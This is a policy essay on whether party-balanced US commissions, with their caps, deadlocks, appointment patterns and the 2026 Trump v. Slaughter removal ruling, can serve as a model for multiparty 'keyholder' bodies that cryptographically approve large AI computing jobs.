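# Party balance and deadlock in public commissions as a model for bodies that hold the keys to AI compute

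## Keyholder bodies for AI compute, and the arithmetic of party balance

A keyholder body is a group of people who must jointly approve certain AI computing jobs before they can run. Each member controls a secret cryptographic key, and the chips start a job only once enough members have used their keys. Several authors have proposed such bodies since 2020, but nobody appears to have built one, let alone one that divides its seats between political parties.

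Party-balanced bodies are common in fields other than AI compute, such as elections and market regulation. Many US commissions limit how many members may come from one party, and some foreign bodies have comparable rules. Their record of split votes, empty seats and workarounds is the closest available evidence of how a party-balanced keyholder body would behave.

### Compute, and the case for shared approval

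"Compute" is shorthand for computing power, and in AI it mostly means the specialised chips that train and run models. During training, a model learns from data; running the finished model is called inference. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of these chips, linked into a cluster inside a large data centre.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that the physical properties of compute make it easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. People can easily copy data, algorithms and finished models, but not chips. An inspector can find a large data centre, a government can keep chips from a buyer, a regulator can count the operations that a cluster performs, and only a few firms make the chips. The paper surveys a dozen possible policies, though Sastry, Heim and their colleagues differed widely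 over which, if any, were desirable. One of the most drastic policies is multiparty control of training runs.

Under multiparty control, several parties share what Sastry and colleagues call the "start switch" for a large computing job. Engineers would modify chips and software so that a job starts only when every party has signed it cryptographically, which would give the parties digital votes and vetoes over the riskiest training and inference. The precedent they cite is the permissive action link, a security system that unlocks a nuclear weapon only when more than one authorised person takes part. Requiring a second signature guards against one person's mistake or malice and makes it clearer who is accountable for the decision. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

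*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an earlier research agenda, has a section on "shareable execution control". The simplest case is a computer that runs a program only after several users have entered their passwords. In the section's example, two institutes give each other some control over how they use their technology. This might keep them from racing each other, and might restrain whichever is more willing to take risks.

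Another argument concerns people who already hold power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has until now needed the cooperation of many others, any of whom might refuse, and that AI able to do those people's work would remove this obstacle. Forethought, which published that paper, applies the concern to the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. Companies are badly placed to police these uses, in part because government contracts often forbid them to retain data, and legislatures often lack the access and capacity to do so. Once AI has replaced the officials, nobody remains to refuse or delay an unlawful order. A keyholder body would again give a few people the chance to refuse, before the computing starts.

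The two arguments call for different keyholders. Almost any second signature, even a colleague's, helps against carelessness. But if one faction is trying to seize power, a second signature from that faction gives no protection, so the keyholders' political allegiance starts to matter.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that a shared start switch, which stops a lone actor from doing great harm to everyone else, gives every holder of a veto enormous power over technical progress. They point to cases in which well-meant vetoes blocked the aims they were supposed to serve. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design study for chips that enforce rules on their own workloads, contains a related warning that whoever can set the rules can, with very little effort, exert great power over how people use the devices. Keyholders also need information about a job to judge it,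 but some of that information is private or commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues suggest that cryptographic proofs might one day establish particular facts about a training run without disclosing the rest.

### What holding a key means

Someone who holds a key can use a secret number to produce a digital signature that nobody else can. A chip that stores the matching public number can check the signature without having the secret number.

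*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a chip might act on the result. Each AI chip would contain thousands of independent "security blocks". Each block would check that an authorisation licence is authentic, and would generate a fresh random number for the exchange so that nobody could reuse an old licence. Having so many blocks would help the chip resist physical attack, because disabling a few of them would not unlock it.

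Petrie's blocks check whether a licence is genuine, but proposals differ on how many people must sign it. Sastry and colleagues require every party's signature. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the design study, would have chips accept new rules only after all the participants in an agreement, or some large fraction of them, had signed. Participants would vote on the rules, and the chip would handle individual jobs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews twenty hardware mechanisms and finds that proposals for multiparty control range from unanimity to a majority of a defined set of governments. To require fewer than all the signatures, engineers could use a threshold key, which they split into n shares so that it can be used with any k of them but no fewer.

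Ansari rates multiparty control "speculative", the lowest of four grades of readiness, and reports that no prototype exists. Treaty designers still favor the general idea. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI chips, four of which include an authority's approval before training. That authority may be a single office, however, and it is a keyholder body only if several people must agree.

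### The question the proposals leave open

For a domestic scheme, Sastry and colleagues name government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as possible keyholders, and add that keyholders should have incentives to assess risk accurately. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which takes up their signature scheme, adds that no single government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over enforcement. Ansari lists how to select signatories among the major open questions, along with how to manage keys and what to do when a signatory does not respond.

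Choosing which institutions hold the keys solves only a small part of the problem. Suppose a regulator, an audit office and a security agency each hold one key. If one president appoints all three heads and can dismiss them at will, the president effectively controls all three keys. The rules also need to cover who appoints each keyholder, how long they serve, who fills an empty seat and what happens until it is filled.

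Party balance is one old way to decide who is appointed. It suits a domestic body, where the fear is that the governing party will use state power against everyone else. It is of little use in a treaty between governments, because the rivals there are states.

The simplest form of party balance is a party cap, which limits how many members of a body may belong to one party, usually to a bare majority such as three of five. A cap doesn't guarantee the smaller party any seats, since people of no party could fill the rest. An even split goes further by giving two parties equal numbers of seats. A neutral seat is one held by someone who belongs to neither major party. All of these are supposed to prevent capture by one party, in which one party's members can make the body act without anyone else's consent.

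A body can also fail by not acting. In a deadlock, enough members are present, but a proposal lacks the required votes. A quorum is the number of members who must be in office or present before the body may act. The body loses its quorum when too few members are in office. Members can end a deadlock by changing their minds, but only whoever fills the seats can restore a quorum.

How much harm either failure does depends on the default outcome, which is what happens when the body reaches no decision. If members must sign before a training run starts, the run does not start without a decision. If they must renew a licence that keeps a cluster working, failing to decide interrupts work already under way. Ansari describes one licensing scheme, from a report by the research organisation RAND, in which chips fall to 1 percent of their performance when the licence expires. If the members' task is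 instead to order a halt, the run continues until they agree to stop it. A faction that can block decisions can therefore stop AI work in the first two cases and keep it going in the third.

### Three counts

Let a body have n seats, and let q be the number of votes it needs in order to act. Take q as a fixed number that does not shrink when members stay away. A threshold key works like this, since the share of an absent holder contributes nothing. Three counts follow:

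- q members can act.
- n − q + 1 members can block. If that many withhold their votes, only q − 1 remain, which is one too few.
- n − q + 1 vacancies stop the body, by the same subtraction.

An empty seat or an abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. With v seats empty, n − v − q + 1 of the remaining members are enough to block, so each vacancy reduces the number needed by one.

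Some bodies have quorum or voting rules that change these numbers. If the quorum is higher than q, fewer vacancies can stop the body. For example, a five-seat body that needs three votes and a quorum of four cannot act with two vacancies, even if all three remaining members agree. Other bodies require only a majority of the members present, so q is not fixed. In a five-seat body with a quorum of three, two members can carry a decision.

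When every party must sign, q equals n and n − q + 1 equals one, so any single holder can block a decision. A single vacancy, lost key or unanswered message can also block it, which is why Ansari's question about the unresponsive signatory matters. If q were half of n or less, two separate groups could act on contrary decisions at the same time, so a sensible q is always more than half of n.

### Four bodies compared

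The table applies the counts to four bodies, assuming that members of a party vote together. Party A and party B are the two major parties, and the last three seats in the nine-seat body are neutral.

| Seats and split | Votes needed to act (q) | Votes that block, or vacancies that stop the body (n − q + 1) | Who can act alone | Who can block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seats, 3–2 | 3 | 3 | Party A | Party A |
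| 5 seats, 3–2 | 4 | 2 | Neither party | Either party |
| 6 seats, 3–3 | 4 | 3 | Neither party | Either party |
| 9 seats, 3–3–3 | 5 | 5 | Neither party | Neither party |

In the plain party-cap design, a body has five seats and needs three votes to act. Party A has three members, so it can win any party-line vote. Party B's two members can ask questions, see documents and publish dissents, which may be valuable, but they cannot block party A. If these five people held the keys to a computing cluster, party A could start any job it wanted. If one of party A's seats became vacant, each party would have two members and, with three votes still needed, could block the other.

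If the requirement rises to four votes, party A needs one vote from party B, so party B's two members can together veto any decision. The body also becomes more fragile, because two vacancies are now enough to stop it, rather than three. With one vacancy, any of the four remaining members can veto a decision.

The six-seat body is structured like the US Federal Election Commission, which has six seats and needs four votes for its main decisions. Neither party can reach four votes alone, and either can block the other by voting together. For a party that fears capture, this offers the same guarantee as the five-seat body that needs four votes. But the six-seat body can still reach four votes with two seats vacant, while the five-seat body can do so with only one vacant.

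On a nine-seat body with three members from each party and three neutral members, either party can pass a decision over the other's opposition if it persuades two neutral members. The two parties together have six votes and can act over the objections of all three neutral members. A party also needs two neutral members to block a decision, so neither has a veto of its own. But if two neutral seats fall empty, a decision still needs five votes, so three of the seven remaining members can block it. Each party then has a veto without any change in the rules.

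### Why protection from capture is a veto

The veto that appears in the second and third bodies is no accident of the numbers. Suppose that two parties fill every seat, with a members from party A and b from party B, so that a + b = n. Party A cannot act alone only if it has fewer than q members:

a ≤ q − 1

Party B has all the other seats, so:

b = n − a ≥ n − (q − 1) = n − q + 1

The right-hand side is the number of members needed to block. So if party A cannot act alone, party B can block. Conversely, if party B can block, party A has at most q − 1 members and cannot act alone. In a body that two parties fill completely, protection against capture by one party is therefore equivalent to a veto for the other.

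This arithmetic holds for any two-party body with a fixed q, whatever its subject. The protection against capture and the minority's power to obstruct are the same feature, so a designer cannot keep the protection and remove the veto by changing the size of the body or the number of votes required.

Protecting both parties at once requires each to have at most q − 1 of the n seats, where q is the number of votes needed to act. So n can be at most 2q − 2, and q must be at least n/2 + 1. A bare majority of an odd number of seats is always less than this, so in a two-party body with an odd number of seats and simple majority rule, one party can always act alone. With six seats and four votes needed, the only division that protects both parties is three against three.

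The arithmetic assumes, but cannot guarantee, that party members vote together. If they often cross party lines, the veto seldom works and gives little protection. In the five-seat body with four votes needed, and in the six-seat body, party B has exactly as many members as it needs to block, so a single defector lets party A act. That defector may be a conscientious member persuaded by the evidence, or someone party A has bribed or threatened, and the vote counts the same either way. Requiring five votes of six would force party A to win over two members of party B, but it would also let any two members block.

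Neutral seats can keep either party from acting alone without giving the other a veto. In a body of n members that needs q votes to act, if party A cannot act alone, then party B and the neutral members can block together. Party B cannot block by itself as long as it holds at most n − q seats. One neutral seat can be enough. In a seven-seat body split 3–3–1 with four votes needed, neither party can act or block alone, but the neutral member decides every party-line vote. Three neutral seats out of nine spread that power out, since a party then needs two of the three neutral votes.

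Neutral seats do not help if the required number of votes, q, is too high. If the nine seats stay at 3–3–3 and q rises from five to six, party A can act against party B only if all three neutral members join it, so party B can block with the help of one. If q rises to seven, any three members can block, so each party regains its veto.

Neutral seats also don't help if the members who hold them favor one party. In the nine-seat body with five votes needed, two neutral members who reliably side with party A bring its total to five, enough to act without anyone else. Party B and the last neutral member have only four votes, one fewer than they need to block.

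## Party caps on US commissions, and who gets appointed under them

The arithmetic of party balance holds only if party B's members side with party B. On most US commissions the president nominates every member, including those from the other party, and so has a chance to fill the opposing seats with people who agree with him. Members of a keyholder body designed the same way could formally belong to two parties but all side with one. Congress has written party caps into law since the 1880s, so there is a long record of whom presidents choose.

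### From the Utah Commission to the New Deal

One of the earliest party caps was in the Edmunds Act of 1882, which barred polygamists from voting or running for office in Utah. The Act created a five-member Utah Commission to enforce the ban, with at most three members from any one party. *Partisan Balance with Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) traces party caps from there to the Civil Service Commission (1883), the Interstate Commerce Commission (1887) and a board of customs appraisers (1890). Reformers of the time were campaigning against handing public jobs to the winning party's supporters, and a cap restrained that practice. But Congress seems to have hardly discussed these first caps, and its reason for adopting them remains unclear.

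Five more capped agencies followed in Woodrow Wilson's first term, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to police unfair business practices. Senators said caps would make agencies less partisan and more expert, but didn't explain how. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, date from the New Deal and also have caps. Each now has five members, with at most three from one party. More than half of the federal government's multimember agencies have a cap of some kind. A handful have an even number of seats and limit each party to half.

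The wording has hardly changed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workplace discrimination, has five commissioners, "not more than three of whom shall be members of the same political party". Such a cap requires only that the remaining members not belong to the party that has reached its limit. A Republican president who appoints three Republicans can therefore fill the other two seats with Democrats, independents or libertarians. Even specialists tend to read more into these clauses. *Partisans & Partisan Commissions* (Brown and Candeub, 2010) describes the FCC's remaining seats as belonging by law to the other major party, and the Technology Policy Institute's *The “Particular Dangers” of Slaughter’s Impact on the FCC* treats the cap as an implicit requirement to appoint the opposition.

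Presidents have seldom used this freedom. Feinstein and Hemel reviewed 216 cross-party appointments made between 1979 and 2014 and found that only seven went to independents. Three of the seven had worked for Republican senators before Democratic presidents appointed them, so they were unlikely to be secret allies of the president. Feinstein and Hemel found a complaint about only one of the seven, Ronald Reagan's 1984 appointment of Mary Azcuenaga to the FTC. They also know of no president who tried to exceed a cap, and of no lawsuit asking a court to overturn a commission's decision because the commission had too many members from one party.

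### The ideology of 578 appointees

Compliance with a party cap is weak evidence of balance if the president can fill the other party's seats with people who belong to it in name only. A 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that presidents of both parties had done this at the FCC and the FTC. James Quello, a Democrat whom Richard Nixon appointed to the FCC, had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign. Two decades later, the Republican senator Bob Dole accused Bill Clinton of filling Republican seats with "Clinton Republicans".

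Feinstein and Hemel tested the suspicion using appointments to 23 agencies from 1979 through 2014. They estimated each appointee's ideology from a database of more than 130 million campaign contributions compiled by the political scientist Adam Bonica. His method places people who give to similar candidates close together on a scale from −2, the most liberal, to 2, the most conservative. The average donor scores 0, and the standard deviation is 1. For members of Congress, the scores correlate closely (0.92) with a standard measure based on their votes.

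They found scores for 578 of 722 appointees (80 percent). Of these, 362 were co-party appointees, who belonged to the appointing president's party, and 216 were cross-party appointees. The table gives each group's average score and the distance between the two.

| President | Co-party average | Cross-party average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter (1979–80 only) | −0.494 | 0.301 | 0.795 |
| Reagan | 0.797 | −0.005 | 0.802 |
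| George H. W. Bush | 0.846 | −0.162 | 1.008 |
| Clinton | −0.875 | 0.747 | 1.622 |
| George W. Bush | 0.873 | −0.830 | 1.703 |
| Obama (2009–14 only) | −1.015 | 0.902 | 1.917 |

Reagan's Democrats were, on average, at the exact middle of the scale. George W. Bush's were about as liberal as the Democrats whom Clinton had chosen for himself. Carter's figure rests on only 20 appointees and could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 1.6, so the starting point is uncertain, but the later gaps are much firmer. (Another passage of the article puts Obama's gap at 1.834, without explaining the difference.)

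Because American politics grew more polarized over these years, Feinstein and Hemel also looked at senior posts that have no cap. Under Reagan, appointees to capped agencies had much the same spread of views as other senior officials. Under Obama, the scores of appointees to capped agencies formed two clusters, near −1 and +1, while those of officials in uncapped posts still formed one, close to Obama's own score. This comparison is the best evidence that the caps led presidents to appoint opponents.

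A custom can apparently work as well as a statute. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees relations between unions and employers, has no party cap in law, but since the Eisenhower years presidents have given their own party no more than three of its five seats. Its cross-party appointees were about as far politically from the presidents who chose them as those at the other 22 agencies. This may be because presidents respect the norm, though a president can abandon it without asking Congress.

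Donations are an imperfect guide to belief. Someone who wants a seat might donate only to show party loyalty. Feinstein and Hemel doubt that this explains much, since a third of the FCC appointees in their data had given to both parties, and FCC commissioners' giving changed little after their appointment. The fifth of appointees with no usable record of donations are a more serious problem, because they may well be less partisan than the rest. If so, the measured gaps are somewhat too wide.

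The data end in 2014. Feinstein and Hemel's *Partisan Balance Requirements From Carter to Obama (and Trump)* describes a later case, Donald Trump's 2017 nomination to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission of Richard Glick, a lawyer for Senate Democrats with a long record of donating to their side. That nomination fits the pattern, but one case can't make up for a decade of missing data. A study of appointees also leaves out the people who never got a seat, and a president can fill his own party's seats quickly and leave the others empty without breaking any cap.

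### Why presidents stopped finding friendly opponents

Feinstein and Hemel consider two main explanations for the widening gap. In the supply-side theory, presidents would still like to appoint sympathetic members of the other party but can no longer find enough competent ones. A Democratic president filling a Republican seat on the FCC needs a Republican who knows communications law. If the Republican Party has a liberal wing, some of the qualified candidates will be liberals. As that wing disappears, the president has to choose among conservatives.

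It did largely disappear through partisan sorting, in which party membership comes to predict a person's ideology more closely. In the 1960s the Democrats included Southern conservatives who were to the right of some Northern Republicans. Over the following decades, white Southern conservatives moved to the Republican Party, the remaining Southern Democrats became more liberal, and Republicans across the country became more conservative.

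The demand-side theory attributes the gap to the Senate, which must confirm nominees. Senators from the other party insist on a genuine member of their own party, and the president gives way when they have the votes to reject a nominee. If that were the main cause, the gap should be widest under divided government, when the president's opponents control the Senate.

Feinstein and Hemel found no such link. In a regression that included both time and divided government, the distance between a president and his cross-party appointees grew by about 0.04 a year. The distance was about 0.2 smaller when the opposition controlled the Senate, the opposite of what the theory predicts. They also looked at three sudden shifts in the Senate under Obama. In 2009 Democrats gained the sixtieth seat they needed to end any filibuster (unlimited debate used to prevent a vote), in 2010 they lost it, and in 2013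 they changed the rules so that a simple majority could force a vote on nominees to agencies. Republican appointees moved in the predicted direction after only one of the three shifts, about what would be expected by chance.

These tests weaken the demand-side theory but don't rule it out. Opposition leaders in the Senate routinely send the White House names for cross-party seats. Brown and Candeub describe another practice, pairing, in which the Senate considers a nominee from one party only alongside a nominee from the other. They think it made commissioners more partisan. Pairing gives the opposition leverage whichever party has the majority, so comparing divided with unified government could easily miss its effect. A steady trend could also reflect either sorting or anything else that grew over the same decades.

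Still, the evidence for sorting is stronger, because the Senate's party leaders moved much less ideologically than the appointees did. Mitch McConnell, who led the Republicans under Obama, scores slightly less conservative than Howard Baker, who led them under Carter, yet the median Republican appointee became clearly more conservative between the two presidencies.

If caps produce real opponents mainly because of partisan sorting, a body that copies the design will get them only on questions where party predicts opinion. On a new question that divides each party, a president could again find members of the other party who agree with him, and the cap would not stop him from appointing them.

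### Minority members as monitors

Under a plain party cap, minority members lose every party-line vote. In what Feinstein and Hemel call the monitoring account, they are still useful because their dissents alert Congress and the courts to questionable decisions, so lawmakers do not have to read everything an agency does. This requires minority members who disagree with the majority and will say so in public.

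In an unpublished 2007 study that Feinstein and Hemel discuss, Daniel Ho estimated FCC commissioners' positions from their votes and found that most cross-party appointees were genuine partisans. The most conservative commissioner in his estimates was a Republican appointed by Clinton, and the three most liberal were Democrats appointed by Reagan and the two Bushes. But Ho also counted 172 dissents and concurrences per commissioner at the FCC, compared with 12 at the FTC and 6 at the SEC, so his findings about the FCC may not hold for agencies with less open disagreement.

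Even at the FCC, most decisions were unanimous in the more than 8,000 final orders from 1977 to 2003 that Brown and Candeub examined. Dissent depended more on the individual commissioner than on party, since members of the same party differed widely in how often they dissented. So whether a minority member raises the alarm may depend on who holds the seat. One who hopes for a job in the industry, or who dislikes conflict, may never do so.

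Party-line splits have since become more common. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Partisan FCC* (2016) counted votes on major orders back to 1994. About 8 percent split along party lines under earlier Democratic chairs, 4 percent under Republican chairs, and 26 percent under Tom Wheeler, the Democrat who was chairman at the time. Dissent can help Congress decide which orders to examine, but it helps less if minority members object to a quarter of all major orders.

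Dissents may now be more useful in court. Experts interviewed for Communications Daily's *SCOTUS' Major Questions Doctrine Seen Driving Increased Dissent Votes at FCC* (2024) link a later rise in dissents at the FCC to the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great importance. The doctrine makes it easier to argue that an agency has exceeded its powers, and a commissioner's dissent can set out that argument for anyone who sues.

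The SEC shows a similar trend by a different measure. In *The Partisanship of Financial Regulators*, Engelberg, Henriksson and colleagues identified phrases typical of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, such as "red tape" and "climate change", and tracked how often regulators used them between 1930 and 2019. Partisanship among SEC commissioners was highest in the 2010s, as more partisan members replaced less partisan ones. Dissents also increased and disproportionately followed party lines, according to WashU Olin, the business school of one of the researchers.

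Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, are not subject to a party cap, and they remained relatively nonpartisan throughout. This suggests that a regulator can stay out of party conflict without a cap. It doesn't show that the cap made the SEC partisan, because the two bodies do different work and attract different people.

A monitor also needs access to information, which the chair often controls. Ho's *Measuring Agency Preferences* opens with a 2008 congressional inquiry into the FCC's Republican chairman, Kevin Martin, in which committee staff blamed his secretive management for distrust among all five commissioners. Using data on 684 current and former members of eleven commissions, Feinstein and Zaring (2024) show that ordinary commissioners have become more likely to resign. They suspect a connection with the growing dominance of chairs and the staff they supervise. Staff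 may also follow the commissioners' politics. Researchers writing for Simon Business School report that lawyers at SEC offices with more partisan enforcement records were more likely to be promoted. A minority keyholder who learned about a computing job only through the chair and the chair's staff would be poorly placed to judge it.

### Whether mixed groups decide better

The deliberation account starts from experiments on group polarization. When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they tend to end up further in that direction. In one early experiment, French students who mildly approved of President de Gaulle approved of him more after discussing him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a single-party commission might drift in the same way, possibly to a position more extreme than any member would have taken alone. He argues that a party cap can check this.

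Studies of US appeals courts, where three judges usually hear a case together, offer some support. Feinstein and Hemel cite work by Thomas Miles and Sunstein, who found that party affected judges' votes much more when presidents of one party had appointed the whole panel than when the panel was mixed. Richard Revesz had earlier found that in environmental cases before the federal appeals court in Washington, a judge's vote depended heavily on who else was on the panel.

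Judicial panels are only a rough guide to commissions. Judges have life tenure, sit in changing combinations and must justify each decision on legal grounds, while commissioners work with the same few colleagues for years, under a chair who sets the agenda, on questions that are often openly political. Sunstein and Miles themselves say that requiring mixed panels might backfire by encouraging judges to see themselves as their party's representatives.

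Commissioners sometimes bargain across party lines. Public Knowledge's *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies*, an insider's account from an advocacy group, describes FCC chairs who valued bipartisan votes because such votes were easier to defend before Congress, so minority members could trade their support for changes to an order. Martin, the chairman whom the congressional inquiry criticized, once joined the two Democrats to pass the commission's first order on net neutrality, the equal treatment of internet traffic. Feinstein and Zaring think such bargaining has given way to party-line voting as politics has become more partisan. Deliberation requires appointees who disagree, but a chair who already has three votes doesn't need to persuade the other commissioners.

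### The complaint that opponents obstruct the president

The third view of minority members, the obstruction account, is an argument against caps. Krotoszynski, Hodge and Wintermyer (2015), in *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism*, argue that caps force presidents to carry out their duties through political enemies. They accept either a cap or protection from dismissal alone, but think the two together may violate the separation of powers. Since 2025 President Trump has attacked that protection by firing minority members. The Justice Department had objected even to caps alone in 1989, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress only one check on such appointments, the Senate's power to refuse consent.

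Feinstein and Hemel reply that a cap can help a new president. SEC commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, one of which ends each June. Without a cap, Obama could have left five Democrats on the commission. Trump, who took office in January 2017, would have replaced one each June and reached a majority only in June 2019. With the cap, he could inherit at most three Democrats, and if Republicans held the other two seats, he needed only the first Democratic vacancy to gain a majority. They cite a count in *Not-So Independent Agencies* (Devins and Lewis, 2008) that covers twelve capped agencies from 1921 to 2005. After the White House changed parties, the new president's party took an average of 13 to 14 months to gain a majority. It took 26 months for the president's own appointees to make up a majority.

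The reply works for commissions that decide by simple majority, where the minority can delay and complain but not block. It fails if a decision requires votes from both parties, because the president can't gain control through vacancies in his own seats, however many there are.

### Sorting and the range of agreement

Partisan sorting has made minority-party seats a better protection, because the people who fill them now disagree with the president. It has also left the two parties with less to agree on. How much this matters depends on the voting rule, as a simple model shows.

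We can place commissioners and policies on one line from liberal to conservative, and assume that each member supports any small change that brings policy closer to their own position. In this example, three Democrats are at −1.015 and two Republicans are at 0.902, the averages for Obama's appointees from each party.

If a change needs three votes, the Democrats can move policy to their own position whatever the Republicans think. If it needs four, then every policy between −1.015 and 0.902 is stuck. A move to the left gets three votes and a move to the right gets two. The stuck range is therefore as wide as the gap between the parties:

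0.902 − (−1.015) = 1.917

With Carter's appointees, the same rule would have left a stuck range of only 0.795. A six-seat body that is split 3–3 and needs four votes has the same stuck range as the five-seat body that needs four.

Real commissioners disagree on more than one dimension, trade votes and change their minds, so the numbers are not forecasts, but the direction of the effect is fairly clear. When the parties overlapped, a majority that needed one more vote could hope to get it from the other party's moderates, so the minority's protection was weak. Sorting has made such defectors rarer, which strengthens the minority's veto and also makes deadlock more likely.

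### Changing party at the Commission on Civil Rights

Partisan sorting makes it harder for a president to find allies in the other party, but his allies can also leave his own party. This happened at the US Commission on Civil Rights, which investigates discrimination but cannot regulate. The president chooses four of its eight members and congressional leaders choose the other four. No more than four members may belong to the same party at any one time.

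In 2003 and 2004, two of the commission's Republicans changed their registration to independent. This left room under the party cap for two more Republicans, and George W. Bush appointed them in December 2004. Six of the eight members were now Republicans or had been until recently, even though the cap was meant to hold each party to half the seats. Officially, the six counted as four Republicans and two independents.

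The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, approved the method in a 2004 opinion. It advised that the party cap applies to the other members' affiliations at the time a new member is appointed. As Feinstein and Hemel read the opinion, nobody has to look beyond a member's party registration. A commissioner could therefore switch affiliation shortly before an appointment, for any reason, and free a seat.

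Feinstein and Hemel leave this commission out of their data because it cannot bind anyone and Congress chooses half its members. They call it the only agency where presidents have repeatedly tried to fill cross-party seats with sympathetic independents. That is somewhat reassuring, but the legal reasoning would seem to apply equally to agencies with real power. Partisan balance statutes generally do not define party membership. *Paved in Good Intentions*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, notes that a court could look at registration, past votes or donations, but people can change all of these to suit the rule.

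Letting the opposition party's leaders choose the commissioners who fill its seats would be more reliable, but the Constitution prevents this for federal bodies with executive power. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a system in which congressional leaders picked four members of the Federal Election Commission. Since then, those leaders have only been able to recommend names, which presidents may ignore.

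### Independents and the Delaware courts

People who belong to neither party object to these rules for a different reason: a law that divides public offices between two parties can exclude everyone else. The law professor Jamin Raskin has argued that party caps violate freedom of speech and association and the guarantee of equal protection, because they discriminate by political affiliation. When the Reform Party, a smaller national party, challenged the Federal Election Commission's cap, a federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 1999 without deciding the constitutional question. The judges reasoned that the president could have chosen the same members without the cap.

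The objection is stronger against a law that reserves seats. Delaware's constitution limited each party to a bare majority on the state's main courts and, for three of those courts, required the remaining judges to come from the other major party. James Adams, a lawyer registered as an independent, sued, arguing that he could not serve on those three courts whatever his qualifications. Feinstein and Hemel (2020) filed a brief that drew on their study of federal appointees. In *Carney v. Adams* (2020) the Supreme Court dismissed the case because Adams had not shown that he was ready to apply for a judgeship, so it never ruled on whether the state may exclude independents.

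Delaware's rule prevents the problem seen at the Civil Rights Commission, because a governor cannot fill the second party's seats with friendly independents. The rule also excludes real independents. Reserving some seats for people of neither party would let them in, but whoever enforced that rule would again have to tell a real independent from a loyal partisan who had just changed registration.

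## The removal of minority-party commissioners since 2025

Party caps govern who may be appointed to a commission, but they don't protect members from removal. On many US commissions, separate laws provided for-cause protection, which allowed the president to dismiss a member only for a reason such as neglect of duty. President Trump began firing protected commissioners in early 2025, and the Supreme Court then struck down the protection at the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). A federal keyholder body would be subject to that ruling unless its members fell within one of the few exceptions the Court has left open.

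### The firings at the Federal Trade Commission

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans. On his first day he made one of the Republicans, Andrew Ferguson, its chair. The previous chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as outgoing chairs customarily do, leaving two members from each party. Trump had already sent the Senate a nominee for her seat, who would have given Republicans a 3–2 majority, the largest the cap allows.

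In March 2025, President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without waiting for the Senate to confirm a third Republican. He had nominated Slaughter in 2018, and the Senate had confirmed her unanimously. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he accused neither of any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and cited his authority under Article II of the Constitution, which establishes the presidency.

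Firing them brought Trump control a little sooner than a confirmation would have. It also cost the FTC its internal monitors.

Both commissioners sued, but Bedoya later resigned and the court dismissed his claims. Slaughter won in the district court because of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a case about the same agency and the same removal clause. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner, and the Supreme Court unanimously ruled the firing unlawful. In September 2025 an appeals court refused to suspend the order that let Slaughter work, because the Supreme Court had already decided the issue. The Supreme Court then suspended the order and took the case, so Slaughter was out of office while the justices considered whether Trump had the right to remove her.

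### What the Court decided

The Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in a president. The president needs other officials to help carry out the laws, but Roberts holds that the power they use is still the president's. He reasons that voters could not fairly hold the president responsible for the results if officials could use that power against the president's wishes, so the president must be free to dismiss them for any reason.

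Roberts finds the same view in the First Congress, which created the first government departments in 1789. After a long debate, it chose wording that assumed the president could remove the department heads. He also relies on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court struck down a law that barred the president from dismissing a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

The 1935 Court avoided applying *Myers* by finding that the FTC exercised no executive power, because its work was partly like a legislature's and partly like a court's. Roberts wrote that later decisions had abandoned this description. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court for penalties. The majority classified all of this as executive power and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

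The FTC's party balance did not help Slaughter. Roberts lists it among several features that lower courts thought might explain which agencies *Humphrey's Executor* protected, and he takes the courts' disagreement as a sign that nobody knew how to apply the case.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replies that the Constitution does not mention dismissing officials, apart from impeachment, which is a power of Congress. She reads the 1789 debate as settling whether a president could remove officials without the Senate, but not whether Congress could limit his reasons. Congress had been creating protected commissions since 1887, and presidents of both parties had signed the laws. Sotomayor also argues that a president can now evade any bipartisan membership rule by firing everyone from the other party, and gives the FTC as her example.

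Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but wrote separately about its consequences. Commissions can make rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, and presidents now control those powers too. A business that has offended the White House might survive an investigation by one agency, he writes, only to face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. He doubts that Congress would have given commissions so much power if it had expected presidents to control them. He would return lawmaking to Congress and the judging of private disputes to the courts, rather than restore the commissioners' protection from removal.

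The ruling left the rest of the FTC's statute in force, including the party cap. Roberts notes that in earlier cases of this kind, the Court cut out only the invalid removal clause. On the day of the decision, the FTC complied with the cap even though its only two commissioners were both Republicans.
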